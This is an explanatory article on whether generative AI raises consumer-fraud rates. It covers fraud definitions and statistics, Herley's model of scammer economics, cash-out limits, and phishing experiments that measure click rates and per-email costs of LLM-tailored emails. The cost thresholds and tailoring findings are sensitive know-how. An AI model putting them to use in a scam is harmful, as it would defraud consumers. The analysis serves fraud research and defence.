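# Does AI Make Fraud Cheap Enough to Raise Consumer-Fraud Rates?

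## What is a fraud base rate, and how could AI change it?

Consumer fraud means deceiving a person in order to take their money or payment details. The Office for National Statistics estimated from its victim survey that there were 9.7 million crimes in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, and nearly half were fraud of some kind. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, speech or video on request, came into wide public use after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It can do much of what fraudsters used to do by hand, for very little money. If consumers now fall victim more often as a result, the base rate of consumer fraud has risen. In statistics, a base rate is how common something is before one knows anything about the particular case.

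### Fraud, scams and deceptive marketing

Some consumer fraud involves no persuasion. For example, a criminal fits a ticket machine with a device that copies a traveller's card, and someone later spends her money. When a third party makes a payment without the account holder's consent, it is called unauthorised fraud.

A scam is consumer fraud in which the fraudster persuades the victim to pay or hand over information. In a typical case, a customer receives a fake bank security alert and moves her savings to "protect" them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) counts this type of scam among the costliest. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, breaks a scam into steps in which the scammer contacts the victim, engages them with a story, and asks for a payment. In Britain, a scam in which the victim makes the bank transfer herself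 is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

Deceptive marketing is false or misleading selling, including fake shops, adverts, endorsements and reviews. The FTC (2025) describes a case in which it and the state of Florida alleged that a company sold medical alarms through automated phone calls, falsely claiming endorsements from bodies such as the American Heart Association. The alarms existed, so the case is near the boundary between fraud and other deceptive marketing. *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud* (Beals, DeLiema and Deevy, 2015) draws that boundary by intent. A fraudster means to give nothing of value, or far less than promised, in a deal "no reasonable person would agree to" if told the truth. A fake shop that never ships anything is therefore both fraud and deceptive marketing. The paper acknowledges that the line is often hard to draw, since a parcel may fail to arrive because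 of fraud or because a warehouse is badly run.

Official bodies define these categories differently. The United States has no government-wide definition of a scam, and FTC officials told Bagdoyan's office that they have used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. Beals and colleagues exclude card fraud and identity theft because nobody persuaded the victim of anything. British statisticians include card fraud, which makes up more than half of their total. The British headline figure can therefore rise because of stolen card numbers alone, even if the number of scams doesn't change.

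Definitions of fraud also differ in what makes someone a victim. Beals and colleagues require a loss of money. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2025) counts anyone who responded to a scam as having "experienced" it, even if they only opened a link or asked for more information. The choice greatly affects the count. The Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million fraud incidents for the year to March 2025, of which about 3 million involved a loss. The victim got all the money back in 2.1 million of those and did not in the other 900,000 or so.

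### Two base rates

The victimisation rate is either the share of people who fall victim to fraud in a year or the number of incidents per head. The two differ when someone is defrauded more than once. If one resident in a village of a hundred loses money to three fake shops in a year, 1% of residents are victims, but there are three incidents per hundred people.

The encounter rate is the share of the messages, shops or reviews a consumer sees that are fraudulent. Suppose a woman gets 50 messages a month that claim to be from banks and delivery firms, and 5 of them are fake. Her encounter rate for these messages is 10%. If fraudsters triple their output while the number of genuine messages stays at 45, then 15 out of 60 are fake and the rate rises to 25%. She may fall for none of them, so the victimisation rate may not change, but she now has good reason to doubt every such message, including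 the genuine ones.

Crime statistics provide very little information about the encounter rate. For example, the Office for National Statistics explained in reply to an enquiry that merely receiving a phishing email, which tries to trick people into clicking or revealing data, does not count as a crime in either its crime survey or the police data. Under the British counting rules, the person must have responded in some way, such as by clicking a link or ringing a number. The survey has asked about phishing separately, and Thomas reported from the results for the year to March 2022 that half of adults in England and Wales had received a phishing message. This figure is the share of people reached, not the share of their messages that were fake. To measure the share of messages, shops or reviews that are fake, someone has to examine them directly.

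### From attempts to victims

For scams, the link between what fraudsters send and what consumers suffer is a multiplication:

victims = attempts × share that get through × share who respond × share of those who pay

An attempt might be an email, a call or an advert. It gets through if no spam filter, phone company or platform stops it. In the last step, the target pays or hands over the details the scammer wants.

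The shares can be very small. In the same phishing survey, about 3% of recipients replied or clicked, according to Computer Weekly's *Fraudsters adapt phishing scams to exploit cost-of-living crisis*, and about 11% of those who responded gave up personal information, according to Tech Monitor. That is roughly one recipient in 300, and giving up information does not necessarily mean losing money.

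Now take an invented case in which AI lets fraudsters send three times as many messages, and better ones, while the filters improve too.

| Step | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Get through | 10%, or 100,000 | 4%, or 120,000 | × 0.4 |
| Respond | 1%, or 1,000 | 1.5%, or 1,800 | × 1.5 |
| Pay | 20%, or 200 | 20%, or 360 | × 1 |

The number of victims rises to 1.8 times its previous level (3 × 1.5 × 0.4). Attack volume at the mail servers triples, but only a fifth more fraudulent messages reach anyone. If the average victim loses half as much as before, the total stolen falls by a tenth (1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9). A newspaper could therefore accurately report either a rise or a fall in fraud for the same year, depending on which measure it used.

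Something similar happens in real data. The FTC found that between 2020 and 2024, the number of Americans aged 60 and over who reported losing money to fraud rose by 59%, while the total they reported losing rose about fourfold. Very large losses account for most of the gap. In 2024, losses of more than $100,000 made up 5% of older adults' loss reports and 68% of the money they reported losing. In Australia, the government's National Anti-Scam Centre received slightly fewer reports in 2025 than in 2024, and the median loss fell from $500 to $400. The centre interprets the lower median as a sign that criminals are successfully targeting more people for smaller amounts. That may be right, but a lower median alone shows only that the mix of reported losses has changed.

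The formula is a simplification. Its factors affect one another. People who get ten fake delivery notices a week may stop responding to any of them, so tripling the attempts can lower the response rate. The formula also gives the number of incidents, not the number of victims, since the same person can pay twice. It describes scams, whereas unauthorised card fraud involves a different series of steps, from the theft of the card details to a purchase that the bank fails to block.

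### What generative AI can supply

A large language model (LLM), a generative AI system that produces text and can hold a conversation, writes fluently in almost any widely used language, so a fraudster doesn't need to write the victim's language well, or at all. An LLM can also tailor a message to the recipient if it is given some facts about them. Tailored phishing is called spear phishing, and it used to require a person to spend time on each target. If the target replies, an LLM can continue the exchange, for weeks if necessary.

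Other systems imitate a real person, either in synthetic speech (a voice clone) or in images or video (a deepfake). Others make the product photographs and web pages for a shop that does not exist.

Before AI, fraudsters could get all of this by hiring writers, callers and designers. AI changes the price and the quantity, and how much that matters depends on which costs were limiting scams. Cheap text and websites should mainly raise the number of attempts. Personal detail or a familiar voice would affect the share of people who respond, and patient conversation would affect the share who pay. The share of attempts that get delivered could rise or fall, because the companies that run the filters can use AI too.

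Much fraud involves no conversation that AI could improve. The Office for National Statistics found that the offender and the victim had no contact in 79% of the incidents in the survey for the year to March 2025, and in 90% of bank and credit account fraud incidents. This limits the effect that better persuasion could have on the overall total. AI could still contribute to some of these incidents, since a customer can lose money to a fake shop without communicating with its owner.

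### Where fraud figures come from

Fraud figures come mainly from victim surveys, from complaints to authorities and from the records of banks.

In a victim survey, interviewers ask a sample of the public what happened to them over the past year, whether or not they told anyone. This is usually the best source for trends, because changes in people's willingness to report fraud don't affect it. The British survey, which is conducted face to face, leaves out businesses, tourists and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. Its results also lag, and the Office for National Statistics notes that the interviews behind the figures for the year to June 2026 cover crimes going back to July 2024. No survey can count victims who haven't noticed the fraud or don't want to tell an interviewer about it.

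Survey design can change even the direction of a trend. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026), a survey of more than 10,000 computer users from online panels, found that the share who had fallen victim to online fraud and scams in the past year rose from 9.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in 2025. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which interviews a general household sample by telephone, found that scam victimisation fell from 3.1% in 2023–24 to 2.7% in 2024–25 (*1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud*, 2026). The surveys cover overlapping but different periods, sample different populations and count different kinds of fraud, so neither result refutes the other. Comparing the earlier figure from one survey with the later figure from the other would make scams appear to have more than tripled or to have fallen by more than 70%, depending on which survey supplied the earlier figure.

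Complaints to authorities are quick and detailed, but they come from a small, self-selected minority of victims. One study that the FTC cites found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints. When so few victims complain, a small change in their habits can look like a large change in fraud. If the share who complain rises from 5% to 6% in a year, complaints increase by a fifth even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Two economists found that making the FTC's reporting website easier to use also substantially increased the number of reports. At the FBI's internet crime centre, according to Bagdoyan, the complaint form has no field for marking a case as a scam, so analysts work out the type of crime from what the victim wrote.

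The total amount lost is the most uncertain figure. Consumers reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024, and the FTC tried to estimate how much they lost in all, including unreported losses. It used nine of its own enforcement cases, in which 2.0% of victims complained when the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% when it was higher. None of the nine had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the reported money. If the 6.7% rate also holds for those losses, Americans lost $195.9 billion. If every loss of that size was reported, they lost $31.3 billion.

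Bank records capture unauthorized payments better than scams in which the customer is persuaded to pay. A bank can often spot a stranger using a customer's card, but a transfer the customer makes herself looks like any other, and the bank may learn of the scam only if she reports it. In the 2023–24 survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, 93% of card-fraud victims had been in touch with their bank or another financial institution about the latest incident, compared with 54% of scam victims about the most serious one. Banks may never record losses in cash or gift cards as fraud. Industry totals also depend on who sends in data. Reports from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, rose by 79% in the year to June 2026, while the victim survey showed a rise of 11%. The Office for National Statistics attributes the 79% rise mainly to greater engagement with UK Finance's members.

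### What would count as a change

AI has changed the victimisation rate if that rate, measured the same way throughout, shows a lasting change that other causes do not explain. The same test applies to the encounter rate, as long as messages, shops or reviews are counted consistently.

Measuring the same way means using the same definition, questions and method of choosing respondents. British reports to the authorities don't meet this standard for the relevant period, because a new reporting system introduced in December 2025 changed how staff record offences. A shift also has to last, since a single year can mislead. Estimated fraud in England and Wales rose by 31% in the year to March 2025, but its largest component, bank and credit account fraud, had only returned to about its 2017 level, according to the Office for National Statistics.

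Other causes of a change in the fraud rate are hard to rule out. Over the same years, people may have shopped more online, criminals may have stolen more card data, and banks may have tightened their checks. Any of these can change the rate without AI. It would suggest that AI contributed if scams that depend on conversation and impersonation grew faster than frauds that need neither, and if this gap appeared only after fraudsters had AI tools.

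A flat fraud rate would not prove that AI had no effect. In the invented example, if filters had let through 2.2% of messages instead of 4%, the number of victims would have stayed at about 200 despite three times as many attempts.

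## Which costs of a scam does AI cut, and when does that create more victims?

Sending a million emails cost almost nothing long before generative AI. Dealing with the replies was expensive, because a person had to write back to everyone who answered, and most of them never paid. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models how this expense affects whom a scammer pursues, and its equations also show how far costs have to fall before more people lose money.

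### Herley's model

A viable target is someone who would pay if the scammer pursued them. A false positive is someone he spends effort on who never pays. Wealth alone doesn't make someone viable. A millionaire who rings her bank before every transfer is a false positive, while a pensioner with modest savings who trusts the caller may be viable. The scammer can't be certain who is viable until he tries, but some people look more promising than others.

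Herley uses six quantities:

- N is the number of people the scammer could pursue.
- d is the density of viable targets, meaning the share of those people who would pay.
- G is the net gain from each viable target he pursues.
- C is the cost of each false positive.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets he pursues.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else he pursues.

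The scammer's expected return is what he gains from viable targets minus what he wastes on the rest:

expected return = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

The simplest strategy is to pursue everyone, which makes tp and fp both equal to 1. This is profitable if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which is the same as

d > C / (C + G)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

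Below that threshold the scammer has to be selective. Suppose he ranks people from most to least promising and works down the list. Near the top, he meets relatively few false positives for each person who pays. Further down he meets more and more of them. He should stop at the point where the next few payers only just cover the cost of the false positives that come with them:

d × (increase in tp) × G = (1 − d) × (increase in fp) × C

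Rearranging this gives Herley's condition for the best operating point:

(increase in tp) / (increase in fp) = (1 − d)/d × C/G

When viable targets are rare or conversation is expensive, the right-hand side is large, and only the top of the list has a ratio that high. The scammer then leaves most viable targets alone, because reaching them would mean pursuing too many false positives.

As the share of people who are viable falls, the number of victims falls much faster. Herley takes a scammer who, given one viable and one non-viable person, can pick out the viable one 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 10% of people are viable, his best strategy is to pursue 82% of them, so about 8.2% of the population become victims. If only 1% are viable, his best strategy is to pursue 34% of them, so 0.34% become victims, a 24-fold drop for a tenfold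 fall in viable people. The drop is steeper when viable people are rarer. If the scammer gains 20 times as much from a success as he loses on a failure, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about 3,500-fold. These multiples come from bell curves that Herley chose for convenience, and he had no records of real scams to check them against.

Herley's work with Dinei Florêncio reached a similar conclusion about internet attacks in general: an attacker who has to make a profit on average will ignore many viable targets. This helps explain why most possible attacks never happen. Someone may use her dog's name as her bank password, but learning a million dogs' names would cost an attacker more than the few accounts they opened were worth.

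The same equations show what happens when the cost falls and the density stays the same. If 1% of people are viable and each false positive becomes ten times cheaper, the scammer's best strategy reaches about 80% of viable targets instead of 34%, so there are about 2.4 times as many victims. He also pursues about 17% of the people who would never pay, up from 1.3%, which brings the total number of people he bothers to roughly eleven times what it was. He is then close to the limit, because cheaper pursuit can't produce more victims than there are viable targets. To exceed that limit, he would have to persuade people who previously would not have paid, which raises d.

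### Why an implausible story can pay

In an advance-fee scam, the scammer promises a large sum in return for a small payment up front. Many of the emails tell an absurd story about the money, involving, for example, a dying widow and a secret deposit box. Herley examined an online catalogue of these emails and found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was already a common phrase. Scammers who invent such stories could easily name a different country.

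In Herley's explanation, the story acts as a filter. Sending the email is nearly free, and the expense starts when someone replies. A ridiculous story puts off people who would have chatted for a week and then backed out. In the following invented example, the scammer gains $2,000 per victim and has two possible emails to send.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
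| People who pay | 5 | 10 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $20 | $8,100 | −$19,800 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $0.20 | $9,981 | $19,602 |

When people handle the conversations, a scammer earns more by sending an absurd email than a plausible one, even though the plausible one would find twice as many victims. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 20 cents, the plausible email becomes more profitable, and switching to it doubles the number of victims.

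Some critics doubt that scammers are this calculating. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails people send, not the ones that succeed. Beginners with no money for anything better may be sending out huge numbers of clichéd emails that rarely work. The linguist Deborah Schaffer, interviewed for Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?*, found Herley's theory persuasive but suspected that many scammers are just doing their best in a language they haven't mastered.

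These objections concern the wording of the emails, but the arithmetic only requires that false positives take some of a scammer's time or money. There is some direct evidence that they do. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a study of a system that poses as a victim and chats to scammers, recorded conversations in which the scammer used the codeword "alaye" early on. Nigerian scammers use it to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on each other.

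Both sides expect scam emails to be better written once scammers have AI, so better writing would not settle the argument. A scammer who uses AI to write the first email but still has people answer the replies would be a more informative case. If Herley is right, that scammer should correct the grammar but keep the absurd story.

### The argument that labour was the bottleneck

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied Herley's reasoning to LLMs in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). They argued that scams were limited by the labour of talking each person round, sometimes over months, not by a shortage of replies. An LLM could do that work, so one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language. They saw this as the real risk,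 while many students were testing whether ChatGPT could write better phishing emails.

In Herley's terms, this is a claim that C, the cost of an attack, will collapse. Schneier and Raghavan also claimed that d, the share of people who would fall for the scam, will rise, because a subtle and adaptable scammer would fool more people than a story about a king's lost fortune. C could fall without d rising. A chatbot no more persuasive than a bored human worker would still lower C and bring the number of victims closer to the limit set by d, but only a more persuasive one would raise that limit.

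The evidence for the fall in C is strong. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had LLMs play both sides of a small marketplace scam and paid about 2.5 cents in model fees for each simulated payment, which is less than a human worker would cost for one conversation.

Cheap labour should also change who gets personal attention. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes attacks whose total cost barely depends on the number of targets from attacks that need effort for each one. Attackers of the second kind reach far fewer people, so they need targets whose unusually high value is visible in advance. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) similarly argues that cyberattackers had to treat all their victims alike because tailoring attacks took so much human effort.

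Cheap tailoring matters most when each scam works on only a few people. In Herley's example, a single scam that worked on all viable targets would catch 34% of them. If the same people were split evenly among 20 different scams, the scammer's best strategy would catch about 2%. The variety protects people because no single group is worth the scammer's expense. By Herley's formula, cutting the cost of each false positive to a twentieth would bring the figure back to about 34%.

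### A worked threshold

Suppose each victim is worth $2,000, and talking to someone who never pays costs the scammer $20 if a human does it and 20 cents if AI does. In the last two rows, the scammer also spends $5 per target on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as accounts, phone numbers and message delivery. The right-hand column shows the result of pursuing 10,000 people who replied, 20 of whom would pay.

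| Cost of each false positive | Density at which pursuing everyone pays | Profit from 10,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 (human conversation) | 0.99% | −$159,600 |
| $0.20 (AI conversation) | 0.01% | $38,004 |
| $25 (human conversation plus $5) | 1.23% | −$209,500 |
| $5.20 (AI conversation plus $5) | 0.26% | −$11,896 |

AI makes conversation 99% cheaper in both cases. The threshold falls to a hundredth of its previous level without the other costs, but only to about a fifth with them. Even then, it is still not worth answering all 10,000 replies.

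The formula also gives the smallest loss worth pursuing. If 1% of the people who reply would pay, the scammer has to take at least 99 times the cost of a false positive from each victim. That is $1,980 with human conversation and about $20 with AI, or $515 if the extra $5 remains. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the writer Patrick McKenzie predicted that within six to twelve months anyone able to buy a $500 gift card would be worth a tailored attack. He thought that at the time such an attack was worthwhile only against someone like a rich technology professional. His $500 is close to the $515 in the example, but he gave it as a hunch, and the extra $5 is invented.

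Cheaper conversations also make it easier to start a scam. Herley considers a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and finds one victim in about every thousand attempts. He has a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success, even if the scam would be very profitable in the long run. At 20 cents an attempt, the same 500 attempts cost $100. He can also afford to learn which targets are viable. He needs examples of viable targets to recognise them, and when they are rare he has to try many people to find any.

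Building the system is a separate cost that doesn't depend on the number of targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) concludes that AI almost always beats traditional phishing once the attacker has recovered this cost. Having to recover it favours large operations over beginners, unless someone sells the system ready-made.

### The costs that remain

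Squire left out the cost of marketplace accounts, listings and payment accounts, all of which a real scammer needs. A fake investment scheme also needs a website that shows the victim's "profits" growing. AI can design the pages, but someone still has to register the domain, pay for hosting and replace the site when a provider takes it down.

In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) argue that cash-out is harder to expand than most other parts of a scam. Cash-out means moving stolen money to where the fraudster can spend it, often through a money mule, who passes it on through their own bank account. He and Loh, who work on fraud at the Singapore-based ride-hailing company Grab, observe that scripts and fake user accounts get cheaper per unit as an operation expands, but every cash-out account needs its own identity check or its own recruit. They conclude that organised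 fraudsters cannot have large scale, low costs and widely dispersed cash-out all at once. Most fraudsters give up dispersal and send the money through a few accounts, which makes them easier to catch. An earlier study of spam that they cite found the same pattern, with a handful of banks processing the vast majority of purchases.

The limit on scams here is the number of mule accounts, not the mules' fees. A mule who keeps 10% of a $2,000 payment reduces G to $1,800. If an AI conversation costs 20 cents, that raises the threshold only from 0.010% to 0.011%. But if a scammer's mules can handle only 50 payments a month before the banks close their accounts, he can collect from only 50 victims a month, even if a thousand are willing to pay.

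Criminals have at least two ways around this limit. One is cryptocurrency, which they ask for in many long-conversation scams. He and Loh tested their idea on card fraud and the abuse of promotions, and they say it is weaker where cryptocurrency lets criminals avoid identity checks. McKenzie adds that criminals favour gift cards and Bitcoin machines for the same reason. Another way is to recruit more mules, which AI could help with because the recruitment is often a scam in itself. On Complex Systems, McKenzie describes fraudsters going back to a previous victim, posing as the investigator on her case, and offering her a work-from-home job forwarding money. An LLM could hold that conversation too, although each recruit brings only her own accounts, which the bank can close.

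*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which an AI scammer is limited by the ability to cash out. The scammer starts with 50 mule accounts for receiving victims' money and cannot get more. Some of the people it contacts are actually "baiters", AI systems that pose as victims to find out where the money goes, and the scammer doesn't know which ones. Whenever a baiter learns the details of a mule account, the scammer loses that account. The researchers simulated 16 campaigns, varying how fast the scammer worked, how much conversation cost and how thinly the baiters were spread. Every campaign ended because the scammer ran out of mule accounts.

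Working eight times faster only made the scammer's run end sooner, after 0.08 days instead of 0.68, with almost the same number of conversations. Cutting the cost of conversation to an eighth raised his average payoff per conversation from 29 to 40 model units. But he also stayed longer with baiters and gave away more accounts, so he completed 543 conversations instead of 758, and his total payoff stayed at about 22,000. He did far better when the same number of baiters had to cover eight times as many contacts. His payoff per conversation nearly doubled, and he completed almost four times as many conversations.

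Much of this follows from the assumptions. In the baseline, around 30% of the people the scammer contacts are baiters, which seems far higher than any real programme could achieve, and a profitable scammer would presumably buy more accounts. Still, the model shows that cheaper conversation may add no victims if something else runs out first. Its break-even point also agrees quite well with Herley's. The baseline scammer loses about 32 on each baiter and gains about 53 on each real person, so by Herley's formula the scammer breaks even when about 38% of contacts are real people. In the simulation, the break-even share was between 40% and 45%.

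People who can put an operation together may also be scarce, and an LLM that chats to victims does not replace them. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraudsters on the underground forum Dread, found that most of the useful material came from a small group of users who connect the stages of fraud, from acquiring skills to extracting money.

### Competition for the same victims

Herley assumes a single scammer, but AI makes conversation cheap for all of them. In the worked example, 20 people out of 10,000 would pay $2,000 each, a total of $40,000. With human conversation, nobody would pursue all 10,000. With AI conversation at 20 cents each, pursuing them all costs about $2,000, so roughly 20 rival scammers could do it before the average one stopped making money. If each viable target has only $2,000 to lose, there are still just 20 victims. The other 9,980 people now get 20 approaches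 each, and the scammers spend most of their savings competing with one another.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) draw on earlier research to describe six stages in how technology spreads among criminals, the last of which is this kind of saturation. A new method first needs suitable conditions. Criminals then have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to expand, get past bottlenecks and avoid defenders. Finally, competition for resources sets a hard limit. They emphasise tedious bottlenecks, such as administration, cashing out and dealing with customers. They also report evidence from underground forums that saturation is already limiting some new uses of AI.

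Saturation limits the number of victims only if the supply of viable targets is fairly fixed, and it isn't completely fixed. New targets appear as people become lonely, lose jobs or inherit money, and more persuasive scams would add people whom current scams don't fool. Fraudsters can also saturate the English-speaking market while barely reaching Icelandic speakers, because few fraudsters speak Icelandic, and an LLM removes that barrier.

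### Which scams should grow most

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Almost all of the work is conversation, so these arguments together imply that AI should cut the costs of this scam more than those of mass phishing, where sending another message was already nearly free.

| Type of fraud | Main limit before AI | Expected change in the number of victims |
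| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance-baiting, fake jobs and other long conversations | Labour, then cash-out | Largest rise, especially where victims pay in cryptocurrency or gift cards |
| Tailored scams on people of ordinary means | Research and labour per target | Large rise from a low level |
| Mass phishing with a link | Filters, response and cash-out | Small rise, unless better messages get more responses |
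| Card fraud without persuasion | Stolen card data and bank checks | Little change |

In conversational scams, most new victims should have little to lose. Before AI, it was worth spending weeks of a human scammer's time on someone with $500,000 in savings, but not on someone with $500. The typical loss should therefore fall as the number of victims rises. The fall in Australia's median reported loss fits this prediction, but the rise in older Americans' losses does not, because it came mostly from very large losses. The number of victims should also grow fastest in countries whose languages few fraudsters speak.

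Lu, Butler and two colleagues ran an early test of the main prediction in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), using 175,430 scams that Reddit users posted as screenshots between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation grew by an average of 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that rely on a link. Romance scams grew fastest, at 168%.

That order matches the prediction, but it is weak evidence about AI. The averages cover the whole period, including more than two years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the gap widened once scammers had LLMs. Two of the four Reddit communities are for people who bait scammers, and they naturally post conversations. The period also coincides with the growth of scam compounds, where criminals force people to work. Forced labour lowers C too, so the theory predicts the same pattern whether the cause is AI or trafficking.

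The labour argument would be weaker if conversational scams grew no faster than card fraud after fraudsters had widely adopted LLMs. It would also be weaker if growth were confined to large losses and to languages that scammers already spoke, since human workers could have produced that growth without LLMs.

The price of mule accounts is a test of the cash-out argument. If conversation becomes cheap and mule accounts are the real limit, fraudsters should bid up the price of an account. If the number of scam victims multiplied while that price stayed flat, cash-out would not have been much of a bottleneck.

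## Do AI-made messages, voices and videos deceive more people?

Cheap labour lets a scammer reach more of the people who would already pay. AI adds to that pool only if it fools people whom existing scams don't. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly by sending test phishing emails and measuring the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. To test voices, they play recordings to volunteers and ask who is speaking, or whether the speaker is human.

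### Tailored emails at a German university

In the most informative email test, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular security training. They describe the test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

The researchers searched the web for each address and found public information about 4,010 of the employees. They had no information for tailoring emails to the other 3,731, so those people received one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset written by a person or an invitation to a staff survey written by an LLM. From the 4,010, the researchers randomly picked 100 people to receive emails tailored by hand by an expert and 600 to receive the generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received emails tailored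 by LLMs, mostly about academic matters such as conferences and possible collaborations.

Overall, 3.9% of people clicked on a generic email, 10.0% on one that an LLM had tailored and 24.2% on one that the expert had tailored. The paper concludes that LLM tailoring almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For example, more of them may rarely use their work email. Comparing only people with public information avoids this problem.

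| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public information, tailored by expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Public information, tailored by LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Public information, generic by LLM | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Public information, generic by person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| No public information, generic by LLM | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| No public information, generic by person | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

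The LLM's click rate is 10.4% here, not the headline 10.0%, because it excludes 133 emails that never arrived. Among people with public information, 5.9% of those who received either generic email clicked, so LLM tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. Because this group's generic emails got only 32 clicks, the true multiple could be from about 1.3 to 2.5.

Fluent writing alone seems to have made little difference. Across all recipients, the LLM's generic email did about as well as the human one (3.7% against 4.1%). Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 9,129 people at another university, in which LLM-written emails were as effective as human-written ones. This supports the expectation that AI adds few victims to mass phishing unless it tailors the messages.

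Tailoring emails helped less when the LLMs had more information about a person. Among the third of people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email and 5.5% on a generic one. Among everyone else with public information, tailoring raised the rate from 6.0% to 12.4%. The researchers found that the LLMs had paraphrased the longer profiles more heavily and used slightly less of them, which made the emails vaguer.

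*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American workers, shows a similar limit. An LLM wrote phishing emails for 180 participants using facts they supplied about their jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each level, the odds that a participant said they would open the link rose by 28%. Someone with a 10% chance of saying yes at the lowest level would have a 19% chance at the highest. But participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the message came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use. They also knew that every email was fake, so their answers show which details are convincing but not how often people would click.

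The subject of an email strongly affects how many people click, even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which an email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. In Braunschweig, the tailored emails had different subjects from the generic ones, and staff had already seen fake password resets in earlier training. Some of the advantage of tailoring may therefore come from less familiar subjects, although choosing a subject that suits the recipient is part of tailoring.

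A week before the first email in the Braunschweig trial, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. This probably made every click rate lower than in a real attack, since an earlier experiment found that people click more when nobody has warned them. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which would normally raise the number that arrive. This may have mattered little here, because the university's commercial security system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. But a criminal who used the same sender names for thousands of emails would be easier to block once someone noticed the pattern.

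### What a tailored email costs

The paper puts the cost of LLM tailoring at about 3 cents an email, based on a detailed calculation for 4,010 emails that includes $20 for web searches and about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics chip. Elsewhere the paper gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people in the LLM group, or 4.5 cents each, and does not explain the difference. At these rates, each click costs 30 to 45 cents, before the attacker pays for web domains and delivery.

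The expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of work per click. At $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average wage, that work costs $1.10. The LLM is cheaper per click even at this wage, but the expert got more than twice as many clicks from the same number of people. An attacker with millions of addresses would choose the LLM, but one with a short list of wealthy targets might still prefer the expert, because each missed target is a larger loss.

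The expert's lead may not last, because the LLMs in this trial were small, free models that ran on one chip and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers and got better profiles from it. The expert's rate is based on 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

### Where "4.5 times" comes from

The most widely repeated number in this field comes from a much smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and didn't know the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

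| Email | Click rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary scam email (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Microsoft (2025), citing the 2024 preprint of this experiment, described the 54% and the 12% in its annual *Digital Defense Report* as "a 4.5x increase" over "standard attempts". Some news reports turned this into a comparison with human-written phishing. The full headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* includes "than human ones", but the human experts in the experiment did exactly as well as the AI. The 12% came from real spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, so the 4.5 compares carefully aimed email with ordinary spam. Microsoft's web summary of the report instead calls AI-driven phishing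 "three times more effective than traditional campaigns".

The number is unreliable even as a comparison with spam, because the control group's 12% represents about three clicks. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

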